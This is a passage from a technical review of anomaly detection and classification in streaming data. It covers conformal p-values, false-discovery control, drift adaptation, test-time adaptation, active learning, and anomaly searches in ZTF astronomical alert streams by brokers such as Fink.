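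Another limit is that the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the actual FPR varies from one set to another. For scores without ties, it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.01, the mean is 1% and the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. Two operators who both followed the procedure correctly could easily get 7,000 and 13,000 false flags on a million ordinary alerts.

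Bates and colleagues also give a stricter version, which is valid at every threshold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. It makes the p-values larger, so the detector misses more anomalies. With 1,000 calibration examples, one form of the adjustment raises a p-value from 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

### Controlling the share of flags that are false

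Someone has to check each flag. A bank, for example, may have to review a suspicious payment by hand and call the customer. Staff therefore care less about the share of ordinary payments flagged than about the share of flags that waste their time. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate (FDR). The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a chosen level α for a batch of m inputs:

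1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The rule in step 2 comes from estimating the number of false flags. A cutoff of t wrongly flags at most about mt ordinary inputs on average. If it flags k inputs in total, the share of false flags is at most about mt/k. This bound equals α when t = kα/m.

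Suppose ten alerts have p-values of 0.002, 0.011, 0.034, 0.038 and six values above 0.2, and α is 10%. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value exceeds its limit, but the fourth is within its limit, and the remaining six all exceed theirs. So k is 4, and the procedure flags the first four alerts.

The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input gets a p-value that is too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main challenge in testing many inputs for outliers. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the FDR, because conformal p-values tend to rise and fall together and the guarantee holds under that kind of dependence. For scores without ties, the FDR is at most α times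 the share of ordinary inputs.

Other procedures can give too many false alarms when p-values are dependent because they were computed from the same calibration examples. One is Fisher's combination test, which pools the p-values of a whole batch to test whether the batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues showed that, with large samples and three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would give a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They also derived a correction.

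Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the full method with an isolation forest on a public dataset, using 1,000 calibration examples and a target FDR of 20%. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false. This is one run on anomalies that were evidently easy to separate, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a harder stream.

The FDR is also an average, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) criticises existing methods for controlling only this average and not the share of false flags in a particular batch. For instance, every flag is false on a night without anomalies, so controlling the FDR at 10% means that the procedure flags something on at most 10% of such nights. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. Versions that decide on each input as it arrives miss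 more anomalies, according to Hennhöfer and colleagues, because they cannot use later p-values.

### Why 999 calibration examples are too few for a million alerts

With n calibration examples, no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the score. With 999 examples, the minimum is 0.001. For a million alerts and an FDR of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.1 / 1,000,000, which reaches 0.001 only when k is 10,000. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 10,000 alerts have the minimum p-value, or an even larger number come close to it. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) gives the general rule that, for m inputs and an FDR of α, the procedure flags either nothing or at least m / (α(n + 1)) inputs.

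Even a perfect detector would fail here. It would give all 100 anomalies the minimum p-value, and about 1,000 ordinary alerts would also receive it because they scored above all 999 calibration examples by chance. The total of about 1,100 is far below the 10,000 needed. The next table repeats the calculation for larger calibration sets.

| Calibration examples | Smallest p-value | Fewest flags possible | Ordinary alerts expected at the smallest p-value |
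|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 100 | 10 |
| 9,999,999 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.1 |

With 99,999 calibration examples, the perfect detector could flag its 100 anomalies along with about ten ordinary alerts. But someone would have to confirm that all 99,999 examples were ordinary, which is twice as many verdicts as Rubin's volunteers had produced when the team trained the second version of its reliability model. Using unlabelled past alerts would avoid that work, but they contain anomalies at about the same rate as the new stream. The new anomalies would then look no more extreme than those already in the calibration set, and the procedure would flag nothing on at least 90% of nights.

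Statistical tricks help only a little. Deng and Fu study randomised p-values, which replace the minimum of 0.001 with a random number between 0 and 0.001. These p-values are still valid if each alert gets its own independent draw, and they sometimes allow flags where the ordinary p-value allows none. But in the example, this would mean flagging at random from among 100 anomalies and 1,000 ordinary alerts. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation does not generally replace a larger calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe ways to reuse the training data for calibration, which give finer p-values but weaker guarantees. Fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores allows arbitrarily small p-values but gives no guarantee.

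Weighting the calibration examples to correct for a shift makes their shortage worse. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) shows that if the new input has too large a share of the total weight, no score, however extreme, can trigger a flag. In a particle-physics test reported in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), weighting kept the false-positive rate at its intended 5% but roughly doubled the smallest possible p-value. The paper recommends basing the calibration set's size on the smallest p-value needed.

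### A fixed error rate or a fixed review budget

Many teams can check only a limited number of alerts a night, whatever the error rate. They can rank the alerts by score and check the top 50, as users of a broker's nightly list do in effect. This doesn't require a calibration set.

| Rule | Fixed in advance | Varies from night to night |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if p ≤ 0.01 | Average share of ordinary alerts flagged | Workload and precision |
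| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | Limit on the average share of flags that are false | Workload, which may be zero |
| Check the top 50 | Workload | Precision and share of anomalies missed |

With a fixed FPR, the workload grows with the stream. If the team instead checks a fixed number of alerts, the workload stays constant but the share of alerts that are real anomalies varies. If a perfect detector ranks 100 anomalies first, a team that checks 50 alerts finds 50 anomalies and misses the other 50. On a night without anomalies, all 50 alerts are false, and the team can't tell this from the ranking before checking them.

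Villar and colleagues expect astronomers to follow up at most about 0.1% of transients. A team that checked 0.1% of a million alerts would check 1,000, so if the stream contained 100 anomalies, its precision could not exceed 10%. For anomalies this rare, a budget is usually more practical than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because few teams have enough confirmed ordinary examples for the procedure to flag anything.

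A team with a large calibration set can check as many of the alerts as it has the capacity for and use the p-values to estimate how many of them are ordinary. For example, if the top 200 of a million alerts all have p-values of at most 0.0001, about 100 ordinary alerts would reach that level by chance, so roughly half of the 200 are probably false alarms.

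## How can a classifier adapt to a changing stream?

A classifier can adapt reliably if it soon gets feedback on which of its predictions were right. Methods that use no labels learn from the classifier's own predictions, so they can reinforce its mistakes. More unlabelled data won't always help, because a harmless change in ordinary inputs can look exactly like the arrival of anomalies.

### Retraining and drift detection

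The simplest method is to retrain the classifier at intervals on a window of the most recent labelled examples. A short window reflects changes quickly but contains few examples, while a long one mixes old conditions with new. Suppose a team gets 50 labels a night. A window of 1,000 labels covers 20 nights, so ten nights after a sudden change, half of the training examples still predate it. A window of 200 labels would contain only new examples after four nights, but it would include only about two examples of a class that makes up 1% of the labels.

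A drift detector can choose the window's length from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, whose window grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change. After each new value, ADWIN looks for a way to split the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it reports drift and discards the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the basic version requires a difference of more than

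ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, a difference of 0.10, and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 checked answers on each side of the change, ε is 0.11, so ADWIN would not yet report drift. With 1,250 on each side, ε is just under 0.10, so it would. At 50 labels a night, the team would wait about 25 nights for the alarm.

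Most such detectors monitor errors and therefore need labels, but *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) points out that ADWIN can monitor any numeric value, including a model's uncertainty. Other detectors compare the inputs in an old and a new window. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) lists several tests for this, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Tests on inputs miss pure concept shift, and none of these detectors supplies the labels needed for retraining.

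### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged but adjusts how cautious its answers are. To build a conformal prediction set, the operator scores how badly each candidate label fits the classifier's prediction and keeps the labels that score no higher than the 1 − α quantile of the scores of past labelled examples. If old and new data are exchangeable, the set omits the true label with a probability of about α. After a shift, it may omit the true label far more often.

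Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α in the quantile with a value α_t that changes after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The error err_t is 1 if the true label was outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The table shows three steps with a target α of 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.005.

| Step | α_t | Quantile used | True label in the set? | α_{t+1} |
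|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 90.00% | No | 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 90.45% | Yes | 0.0955 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 90.40% | Yes | 0.0960 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0965 |

A miss makes the next sets larger, and nine hits cancel one miss. A larger γ reacts faster to a shift but makes set sizes fluctuate more.

The long-run error rate approaches α however the data change. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Since α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ, adding up the updates over T steps gives

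|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

With the values in the table, the bound is 181/T. It guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 labelled predictions, or about a year at 50 labels a night.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. With α fixed, the prediction intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage. The main comparison shows four of the 12 stocks they tested. They chose these four because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

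The method suits volatility forecasting because the true value is known soon after each forecast. A team classifying supernovae could update α_t only when a spectrum arrived, so the guarantee would apply only to objects with spectra. The guarantee is also an average over time, so a system could reach 90% coverage by listing every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time, though neither output is useful.

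### Adapting by minimising entropy

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself, using only unlabelled inputs. *Tent* (2020) does this by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes them more confident. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which standardise each feature using its mean and variance, then multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent recomputes the mean and variance from each new batch and adjusts the scale and shift to lower the entropy.

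The true label plays no part in this adjustment. For two classes, let z be the difference between their scores and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) the probability of "supernova". The entropy H then has the slope

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes z further from zero. If an alert has a 0.6 probability of being a supernova, the update raises that probability, even if the alert is an artefact. All inputs share the same scales and shifts, so the update can also change the predictions for other alerts. A model that assigned every input to the same class with certainty would minimise the entropy.

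*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) attributes the failure to the shift itself, which can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. Minimising entropy then reinforces the wrong groups.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such errors accumulate, using streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption, such as blur or noise, slowly gives way to another. The streams come in three versions that differ in how hard the images are for an unadapted network. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

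| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New mean and variance only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent did far worse than no adaptation at all. Recomputing only the mean and variance improved accuracy, and it carried no errors forward because it starts afresh with each batch. EATA adapts only on confident and varied predictions and keeps the weights close to their original values. It worked on this network, but on a different design, a vision transformer, its accuracy on the medium stream was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. RDumb, the team's own method, selects predictions by a similar rule but returns to the original weights every 1,000 steps.

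*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in a stream of 256 batches. Tent's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other images. This is reassuring for short deployments, but 256 batches are a quarter of the interval between resets in *RDumb*, whose streams ran for about 117,000 batches.

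Accuracy drops sharply after each reset, according to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). *RDumb++* (2026) argues that a fixed schedule may discard useful adaptation or reset the model only after it has collapsed, so it resets when it detects drift instead. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) checks for collapse more directly. It keeps a bank with one entry for each class and periodically has the current model classify all the entries. If the model puts a large share of them into one class, it has begun to collapse. This check needs no new labels, but it would not catch a model that spreads its errors evenly over the classes.

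### Storing suspected anomalies

An OOD detector can adapt without changing any weights by storing inputs that look anomalous and comparing later inputs with them. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each input by its similarity to ordinary training examples minus its similarity to the stored inputs, so a low score means an unusual input. Once the store reaches its fixed size, a new input replaces the stored input most similar to the training examples, but only if the new input is less similar to them.

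In one test, the ordinary images came from CIFAR-100 and the anomalies from very different collections. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the method missed 24.7% of the anomalies, compared with 53.7% for a standard nearest-neighbour detector. The improvement was much smaller for anomalies that resembled the ordinary images, where the method missed 57.0% and the standard detector 61.2%.

The store helps only if it contains mostly real anomalies. Yang and colleagues found that very large stores collected ordinary images and made anomaly detection worse. *TINS* (2026) describes the same problem in detectors that combine images and text. Ordinary inputs that are hard to recognise enter the store and make anomalies harder to distinguish from ordinary inputs, and a growing store can by itself increase the number of false positives.

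*Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) tested a classifier that stores examples of each known class. Even when every initial entry was wrong, the share of correct entries rose steadily as the stream went on. Whether wrong entries multiply therefore depends on how a method selects new entries.

### A model of wrongly stored examples

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, July 2026), a single-author preprint, models how a store fills with ordinary inputs. It covers 96 settings, each combining a network, a set of ordinary data and a set of anomalies. The data are images, text and scanned documents. Anomalies made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream and arrived either at random or in bursts.

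The detector in these tests stores a fixed fraction of every batch, choosing the inputs that look most unusual. It does this even between bursts, when a batch may contain no anomalies. If it keeps 10% of each batch of 64, it stores seven ordinary inputs from such a batch. Later inputs that resemble them get higher anomaly scores, so the detector is more likely to store those too.

Let ρ be the share of stored examples that are really ordinary. The model assumes that the expected share of ordinary inputs among the next additions is

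q(ρ) = a + bρ

where a is the share that would be wrong even with a clean store, and b is the strength of the feedback. If the detector adds k examples and the store then holds n, ρ changes on average by (k/n)(q(ρ) − ρ). It stops changing when q(ρ) = ρ, which gives

ρ* = a / (1 − b)

With a = 0.05, ordinary inputs eventually make up 10% of the store if b is 0.5 and 50% if b is 0.9. If b is 0.95 or higher, the store eventually contains only ordinary inputs.

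Balachandran fitted a straight line to 4.3 million additions and found a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, which gives a ρ* of about 0.91. The preprint describes this as complete poisoning, which is a slight exaggeration. Separate fits for each share of anomalies are more informative (the last column follows from the formula):

| Anomalies in the stream | a | b | ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
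| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Feedback becomes important only when anomalies are more common, as the preprint acknowledges. When they are rare, the store fills with ordinary inputs even without feedback, because the detector has to add something from every batch and there are few anomalies to add.

In bursty streams with at most 10% anomalies, more than 90% of the stored examples were ordinary, and the detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than without the store. The abstract gives 0.163 as the maximum loss, but the main text reports it as the mean, with losses of up to 0.41 in single settings. A repeat with five new random seeds gave a mean loss of 0.114. In a smaller test, the loss rose from 0.08 when the detector stored 5% of each batch to 0.37 when it stored half.

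Balachandran presents this detector as similar to OODD, but the published OODD has no quota and compares new entries with fixed training examples. Yang and colleagues tested OODD on 100 anomalies mixed into 10,000 ordinary images, and its AUROC soon became stable. They shuffled the images, so the test does not show how OODD would handle bursts of anomalies. The collapse is good evidence against storing a fixed fraction of every batch, but weaker evidence against OODD.

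### Judging new entries against a frozen reference set

Balachandran's remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed set of 1,500 ordinary examples instead of the store. The detector computes the candidate's conformal p-value and stores the candidate only if that value is about 0.006 or lower. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure makes the rule stricter when few inputs in a batch qualify. Wrong entries can still occur, but they no longer make further ones more likely.

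In every main run, at most 11.1% of the stored examples were ordinary. But with these settings, the formula implies that at least nine inputs in a batch of 64 must qualify before the detector can store any, so it would never store a lone anomaly.

The AUROC couldn't fall, because the detector ranks inputs by its original score and ignores the store. Using the store for additional flags gave a median gain of zero. Reserving half of the permitted false-positive rate for those flags lowered the anomaly detection rate by a median of 11 percentage points. So the remedy makes the store harmless, but in these tests the operator would have done better without the store.

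The reference set also came from the same period as the test data. A deployed detector usually has only older examples. After a drift, more of the ordinary inputs would look unusual compared with those examples and enter the store.

### Resetting the threshold without labels

Freezing the whole detector causes a different problem. Balachandran used training data to set thresholds for a 10% false-positive rate, but the rate on test data averaged 19.4%. The features of ordinary inputs had become more variable, so more of these inputs crossed the old thresholds.

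The proposed correction sets the threshold on recent unlabelled data:

1. Compute p-values for a window of recent inputs, using the old ordinary examples as the calibration set.
2. Estimate the share of anomalies, π. If all inputs were ordinary and nothing had drifted, half of the p-values would exceed 0.5. If only 45% do, the estimate is 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 10%. Adding a margin for chance gives an upper estimate, π_up.
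3. Set the threshold so that at most a share α(1 − π_up) of the window exceeds it, with another margin for chance.

Even if every flagged input is ordinary, the false-positive rate is at most α(1 − π_up)/(1 − π). This bound is no more than α if π_up is at least π. Drift helps meet this condition because it lowers the p-values of ordinary inputs, which raises the estimate of π. The estimate can be too low if many anomalies look ordinary and there is little drift, and nobody can check for this without labels. An operator can avoid relying on the estimate by fixing π_up at the highest share of anomalies the system has to handle.

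Balachandran tested the correction in 1,695 runs where drift had raised the false-positive rate to at least 12%. The corrected rate was below 10% in every run and averaged 4.2%. In the median run, the detector caught 67% as many anomalies as it would have with an ideal threshold, or 63% in the repeat with new seeds. The test favoured the method because it included only runs with clear drift, which makes the method's main assumption more likely to hold.

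The proof also assumes that the inputs in the window are independent draws from one distribution. Bursts violate this assumption, and the version of the guarantee that allows for them is too loose to be useful, although the correction worked in all 840 bursty runs. The model of the store describes it with only one number, ρ, and the model's coefficients must be measured again for each new kind of data. Balachandran has not yet released the code, and no independent test or critique of the preprint seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

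### Harmless drift and real anomalies can look identical

The preprint also proves that any correction without labels must miss some anomalies in the worst case. This result does not depend on the experiments. Suppose the old threshold flagged a share α of ordinary inputs, and call the scores above it the tail. Now consider two possible streams:

- In stream A there are no anomalies, but the ordinary inputs have drifted. A share π of them now have scores drawn from the tail, and the rest have the old distribution.
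- In stream B the ordinary inputs have not changed. A share π of the stream consists of anomalies, whose scores happen to be distributed exactly like the tail.

Both streams have the same distribution of scores, so a method without labels must choose its threshold in the same way for both. In each, the share of inputs in the tail is π + α(1 − π). Suppose the new threshold flags a fraction d of the tail. In stream A all these flags are false, so keeping the false-positive rate at or below α requires

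d(π + α(1 − π)) ≤ α

In stream B, d is also the share of anomalies that the detector catches, because the anomalies are distributed like the tail. It can therefore catch at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

For α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.10/0.145, or 0.69. Of a million inputs, 145,000 would lie in the tail, and the detector could flag only 100,000 of them because all 145,000 might be ordinary. Someone who knew the stream was B could keep the old threshold and catch every anomaly.

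The ceiling depends on how α compares with π. With 1% anomalies and α = 0.10, it is 0.92. But a large alert stream needs a much lower false-positive rate. If the anomaly rate and α are both one in 10,000, the ceiling is only about 0.50.

Anomalies that look unlike any ordinary input are easier to catch, so a detector can exceed the ceiling on many real streams. The anomalies in Balachandran's tests were also not the worst case, so the 67% result, though near 0.69, does not show that the correction is close to the best possible.

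A few labels would distinguish the two streams in this example. About a third of the inputs in stream B's tail are anomalies. If an expert checked ten random inputs from the tail, the chance that all ten were ordinary would be about 1.5% in stream B and 100% in stream A.

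## How should scarce expert labels be spent?

Labelling a case usually improves a classifier most when the classifier's prediction for that case is uncertain. Active learning selects such cases for labelling, and it has reduced the number of spectra needed to train supernova classifiers. A related method uses experts' judgments to improve anomaly rankings. But labels chosen to improve a model give a biased estimate of its performance, so measuring performance requires a separate set of randomly chosen cases.

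### Uncertainty and disagreement

Active learning runs in a loop. The classifier scores the unlabelled examples, a rule picks one or more of them, an expert labels them, and the classifier retrains with the new labels included.

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example whose predicted probabilities have the highest entropy. With two classes, this is the example whose probability is closest to 0.5. Labeling an alert at 0.5 is more likely to change later predictions than labeling one at 0.98, because the label at 0.98 will probably confirm the classifier's prediction.

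Uncertainty sampling can waste labels on cases that are ambiguous in themselves, such as faint smudges that no amount of training would resolve. Query by committee tries to avoid this by training several models and picking the example on which their votes are most evenly split. If V_k of M models vote for class k, the vote entropy is

H = −Σ_k (V_k / M) log(V_k / M)

Suppose five models estimate the probability that each of two alerts is a supernova:

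| | Five probabilities | Mean | Votes | Vote entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert C | 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.52 | 5 to 0 | 0 |
| Alert D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 3 to 2 | 0.67 |

Uncertainty sampling would pick alert C, because its mean is closer to 0.5, but the committee would pick D. A Bayesian network can make the same distinction with mutual information, which uses the probabilities instead of votes.

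### Choosing supernovae for spectroscopy

Astronomers looking for type Ia supernovae usually take spectra of bright objects that already look like type Ia. This helps them find type Ia supernovae, but it produces a poor training set for a classifier, which also needs examples of the objects it might confuse with them. *Optimizing spectroscopic follow-up strategies for supernova photometric classification with active learning* (Ishida, Beck and colleagues, 2018) compared the usual practice with random choice and uncertainty sampling on about 20,000 simulated supernovae.

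In the first test, a random forest (a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees) started with about 1,100 labels chosen in the usual way and received 1,000 more, one at a time. More labels of the usual kind hardly changed its performance. It found 92% of the type Ia supernovae, but only 36% of the objects it classified as type Ia were type Ia. Random choice and uncertainty sampling both raised that second figure above 70%, but the forest then found fewer of the type Ia supernovae (63% and 72%, respectively).

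A second test imitated a real survey, in which supernovae fade and the telescope can observe only those bright enough that night. The classifier started with a single labelled object and had 161 by the end. Its purity reached about 80% with active learning, and random choice did equally well. The gain reported in the paper's abstract, double the purity with only 12% as many labels, therefore came from abandoning the usual practice and not from active learning. Active learning did improve completeness, finding 27% of the type Ia supernovae compared with 15% for random choice.

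Telescopes usually observe several objects a night, and the five most uncertain ones may be nearly identical. Ishida and colleagues therefore had the program choose five objects one at a time. It picked the most uncertain object, gave it a temporary label drawn at random according to its predicted probability, and retrained before picking the next. After 180 days and about 800 labels, purity was 76% and completeness 44%. The spectra for these labels would have taken almost exactly as much telescope time as the 1,100 chosen in the usual way.

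Query by committee did no better than uncertainty sampling overall. A committee of 15 random forests performed about as well as uncertainty sampling, but a committee of five different kinds of classifier soon performed only about as well as random choice. The five classifiers were very simple models, so their disagreements may have reflected their own weaknesses more than gaps in the labels.

### Active learning on real alerts

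Leoni, Ishida and colleagues (2021), in *Fink*, tested uncertainty sampling on about 23,800 real alerts with known classes from the ZTF survey. Only 6.7% came from type Ia supernovae, which the classifier had to recognise while they were still brightening. It started with ten labels and received 300 more. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| | Random choice | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|
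| Accuracy | 95% | 97% |
| Purity | 87% | 89% |
| Completeness | 24% | 54% |
| Type Ia among the requested labels | 7% | 45% |

Accuracy is not very informative here, because a program that always answered "not type Ia" would be right 93% of the time. The more important result is that completeness more than doubled with the same number of labels. Random selection used most of its labels on ordinary stars and yielded only about 20 examples of type Ia.

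The team measured performance on the alerts that remained after some were selected for labelling, which could favour uncertainty sampling because it had removed some of the hardest cases. The effect is small here, because completeness would still have been about 49% even if the classifier would have missed all of the roughly 135 type Ia alerts selected this way.

Fink also reported 809 early type Ia candidates to other astronomers between November 2020 and October 2021. Of the 535 classified from a spectrum, 459, or 86%, were type Ia. This is weaker evidence for active learning than it seems, because the candidates came from an earlier version of the classifier and a SuperNNova network also had to give each one a probability above 0.5. Astronomers then chose which candidates to observe spectroscopically. Since 274 candidates were left unclassified, the share of type Ia among all 809 could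 be between 57% and 91%.

The labels in these experiments already existed, so retraining never depended on new telescope observations. Möller, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Active Learning for optimised spectroscopic follow-up*, ran active learning live between September 2023 and August 2024. Each night, Fink's software scored about 200,000 ZTF alerts and sent astronomers the ten eligible candidates with probabilities closest to 0.5. The astronomers chose some to observe with a 2.3-metre telescope in Australia, and the classifier was retrained on the results.

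The classifier started with 30 labelled light curves and gained 92 more. It needed at least 127 labels from the public register, to which many groups report, to reach similar performance. The saving is plausible but uncertain because the loop ran only once and was not compared with randomly chosen targets.

The test set was also biased. It consisted of 2,340 supernovae that other groups had chosen to classify, 68% of them type Ia, and contained no stars or active galactic nuclei. But the new labels included flaring stars and microlensing events (stars that brighten because the gravity of a passing object focuses their light), which supernova training sets usually lack. The test could not show whether the classifier had learned to reject these objects.

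### Turning a yes or no into a new ranking

In a search for anomalies, experts usually judge whether an object is interesting instead of naming its class. An ordinary isolation forest can't use these answers, because it ranks examples only by how few random splits isolate them. Active Anomaly Discovery, which Das and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the forest adjustable by giving a weight w_j to every leaf, the end of a branch in one of its trees. An example's score is

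s(x) = Σ_j w_j z_j(x)

where z_j(x) is zero unless x ends up in leaf j. If it does, z_j(x) is higher for leaves that take fewer splits to reach. All the weights start out equal, so the first ranking is that of the ordinary forest. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Show the expert the highest-ranked object that has no label yet.
2. Aim for a score above a cutoff if the answer is "anomaly" and below it if the answer is "ordinary".
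3. Change the weights to meet these aims as well as possible for all answers so far, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.
4. Score every object again with the new weights.

Suppose a forest has three trees and all leaf weights start at 1. An eclipsing binary, a pair of stars that regularly block each other's light, scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. A dwarf nova, a star system with repeated outbursts, shares only the first leaf with the binary and scores 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.3 = 1.15. The expert calls the binary ordinary, and the method halves the weights of its three leaves. The binary's score falls to 0.6 and the dwarf nova's to 0.9, so the dwarf nova ranks higher. Other binaries in the same three leaves also lose half their score. One answer can remove many similar objects from the top of the list, but it can also push down a rare object that shares their leaves.

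Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method asks about the objects it ranks highest, so any question may lead to a discovery.

### Fink's anomaly pipeline

Fink has searched the ZTF stream for anomalies since 25 January 2023. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its first year of results. For each alert, the software computes 26 features of the light curve, such as its mean, amplitude and standard deviation, separately for the green and red filters. Each filter has its own isolation forest, which gives lower scores to more unusual objects. An alert scored in both filters gets the lower of the two scores, and an alert with too few observations in one filter can still be scored using the other.

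Every night, astronomers receive the ten most unusual candidates on Slack and Telegram. Each message includes an image, the light curve, the anomaly score and the number of times the object has been in the top ten over the past 90 days.

The team has retrained the forests several times, partly because ZTF changed how often it observes each field and the alert stream varies with the seasons. Such changes can alter the features of ordinary stars. The current version, in use since 11 December 2025, was trained on 841,200 alerts received between April and July of that year.

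On its first night, the pipeline flagged a rare helium-rich pair of stars during its second outburst. Another observer had discovered the first outburst 20 days earlier. Later finds included a supernova that had flared up about two and a half months before its main explosion. None of 228,016 simulated explosions matched its light curve. The pipeline also found nine new dwarf novae, two of them with uncertain classifications, and 33 supernova candidates, 30 of them new.

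Most of these supernovae had faded long before the pipeline flagged them, so nobody could take a spectrum. In 29 of the 33 cases, ZTF had made its template image while the supernova was shining, so subtracting the template from later images left a steady negative signal. The pipeline flagged the resulting light curve because it was unusually flat. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues list these flat supernovae as both discoveries and contaminants, since the subtraction, not the explosion, produced the strange light curve.

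The other contaminants are more ordinary. Many early candidates were asteroids. Most asteroids appear only once at a given position, so the team removed them by requiring at least four measurements per filter. Nearby stars that move quickly across the sky still trigger alerts because they are no longer where the template shows them. Camera defects and bad weather can also produce strange light curves.

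Volunteers can give candidates a thumbs up or down, and Active Anomaly Discovery retrains a forest on the answers. By 27 January 2026, 31 people had given 789 reactions to alerts in the red filter and 744 in the green. Eclipsing binaries were the only class that everyone considered ordinary and that had enough reactions. After retraining, most of them dropped out of the top ranks. But the team tested this on the same binaries that volunteers had labelled, so the result does not show how well the feedback works on new objects.

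The volunteers often disagreed. Dwarf novae were the most common class both among the objects they marked as anomalies and among those they marked as ordinary. A single forest trained on conflicting answers can't satisfy everyone, and the Fink team now plans a separate model for each expert.

### Why the yields of different searches cannot be ranked

Other brokers have also searched the ZTF stream. According to Pruzhinskaya and colleagues, the broker ALeRCE trained six detection algorithms and had 12 experts inspect the top ten candidates in each of 15 classes. Another, ANTARES, looked for objects with unusual spectra, behaviour or surroundings.

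*Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (Iskandarli, Lintott and colleagues, 2026) used the broker Lasair and trained three autoencoders, one on summary features, one on images and one on light curves, with the common types of supernova as the ordinary class. The three flagged largely different objects. Their top candidates in the test set did not overlap, and in the live stream no two autoencoders shared more than 11 flagged objects.

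| Search | Candidates | Reported finds | What counted as a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | Ten a night for a year | 30 supernova candidates, nine dwarf novae | New objects, among other discoveries |
| ALeRCE | 150 inspected | 7 | Scientifically interesting to the experts |
| ANTARES | Not given | 325 | Transients missing from earlier catalogues |
| Lasair | 206 flagged in 25 days | 87 | Unusual supernova candidates worth following up |

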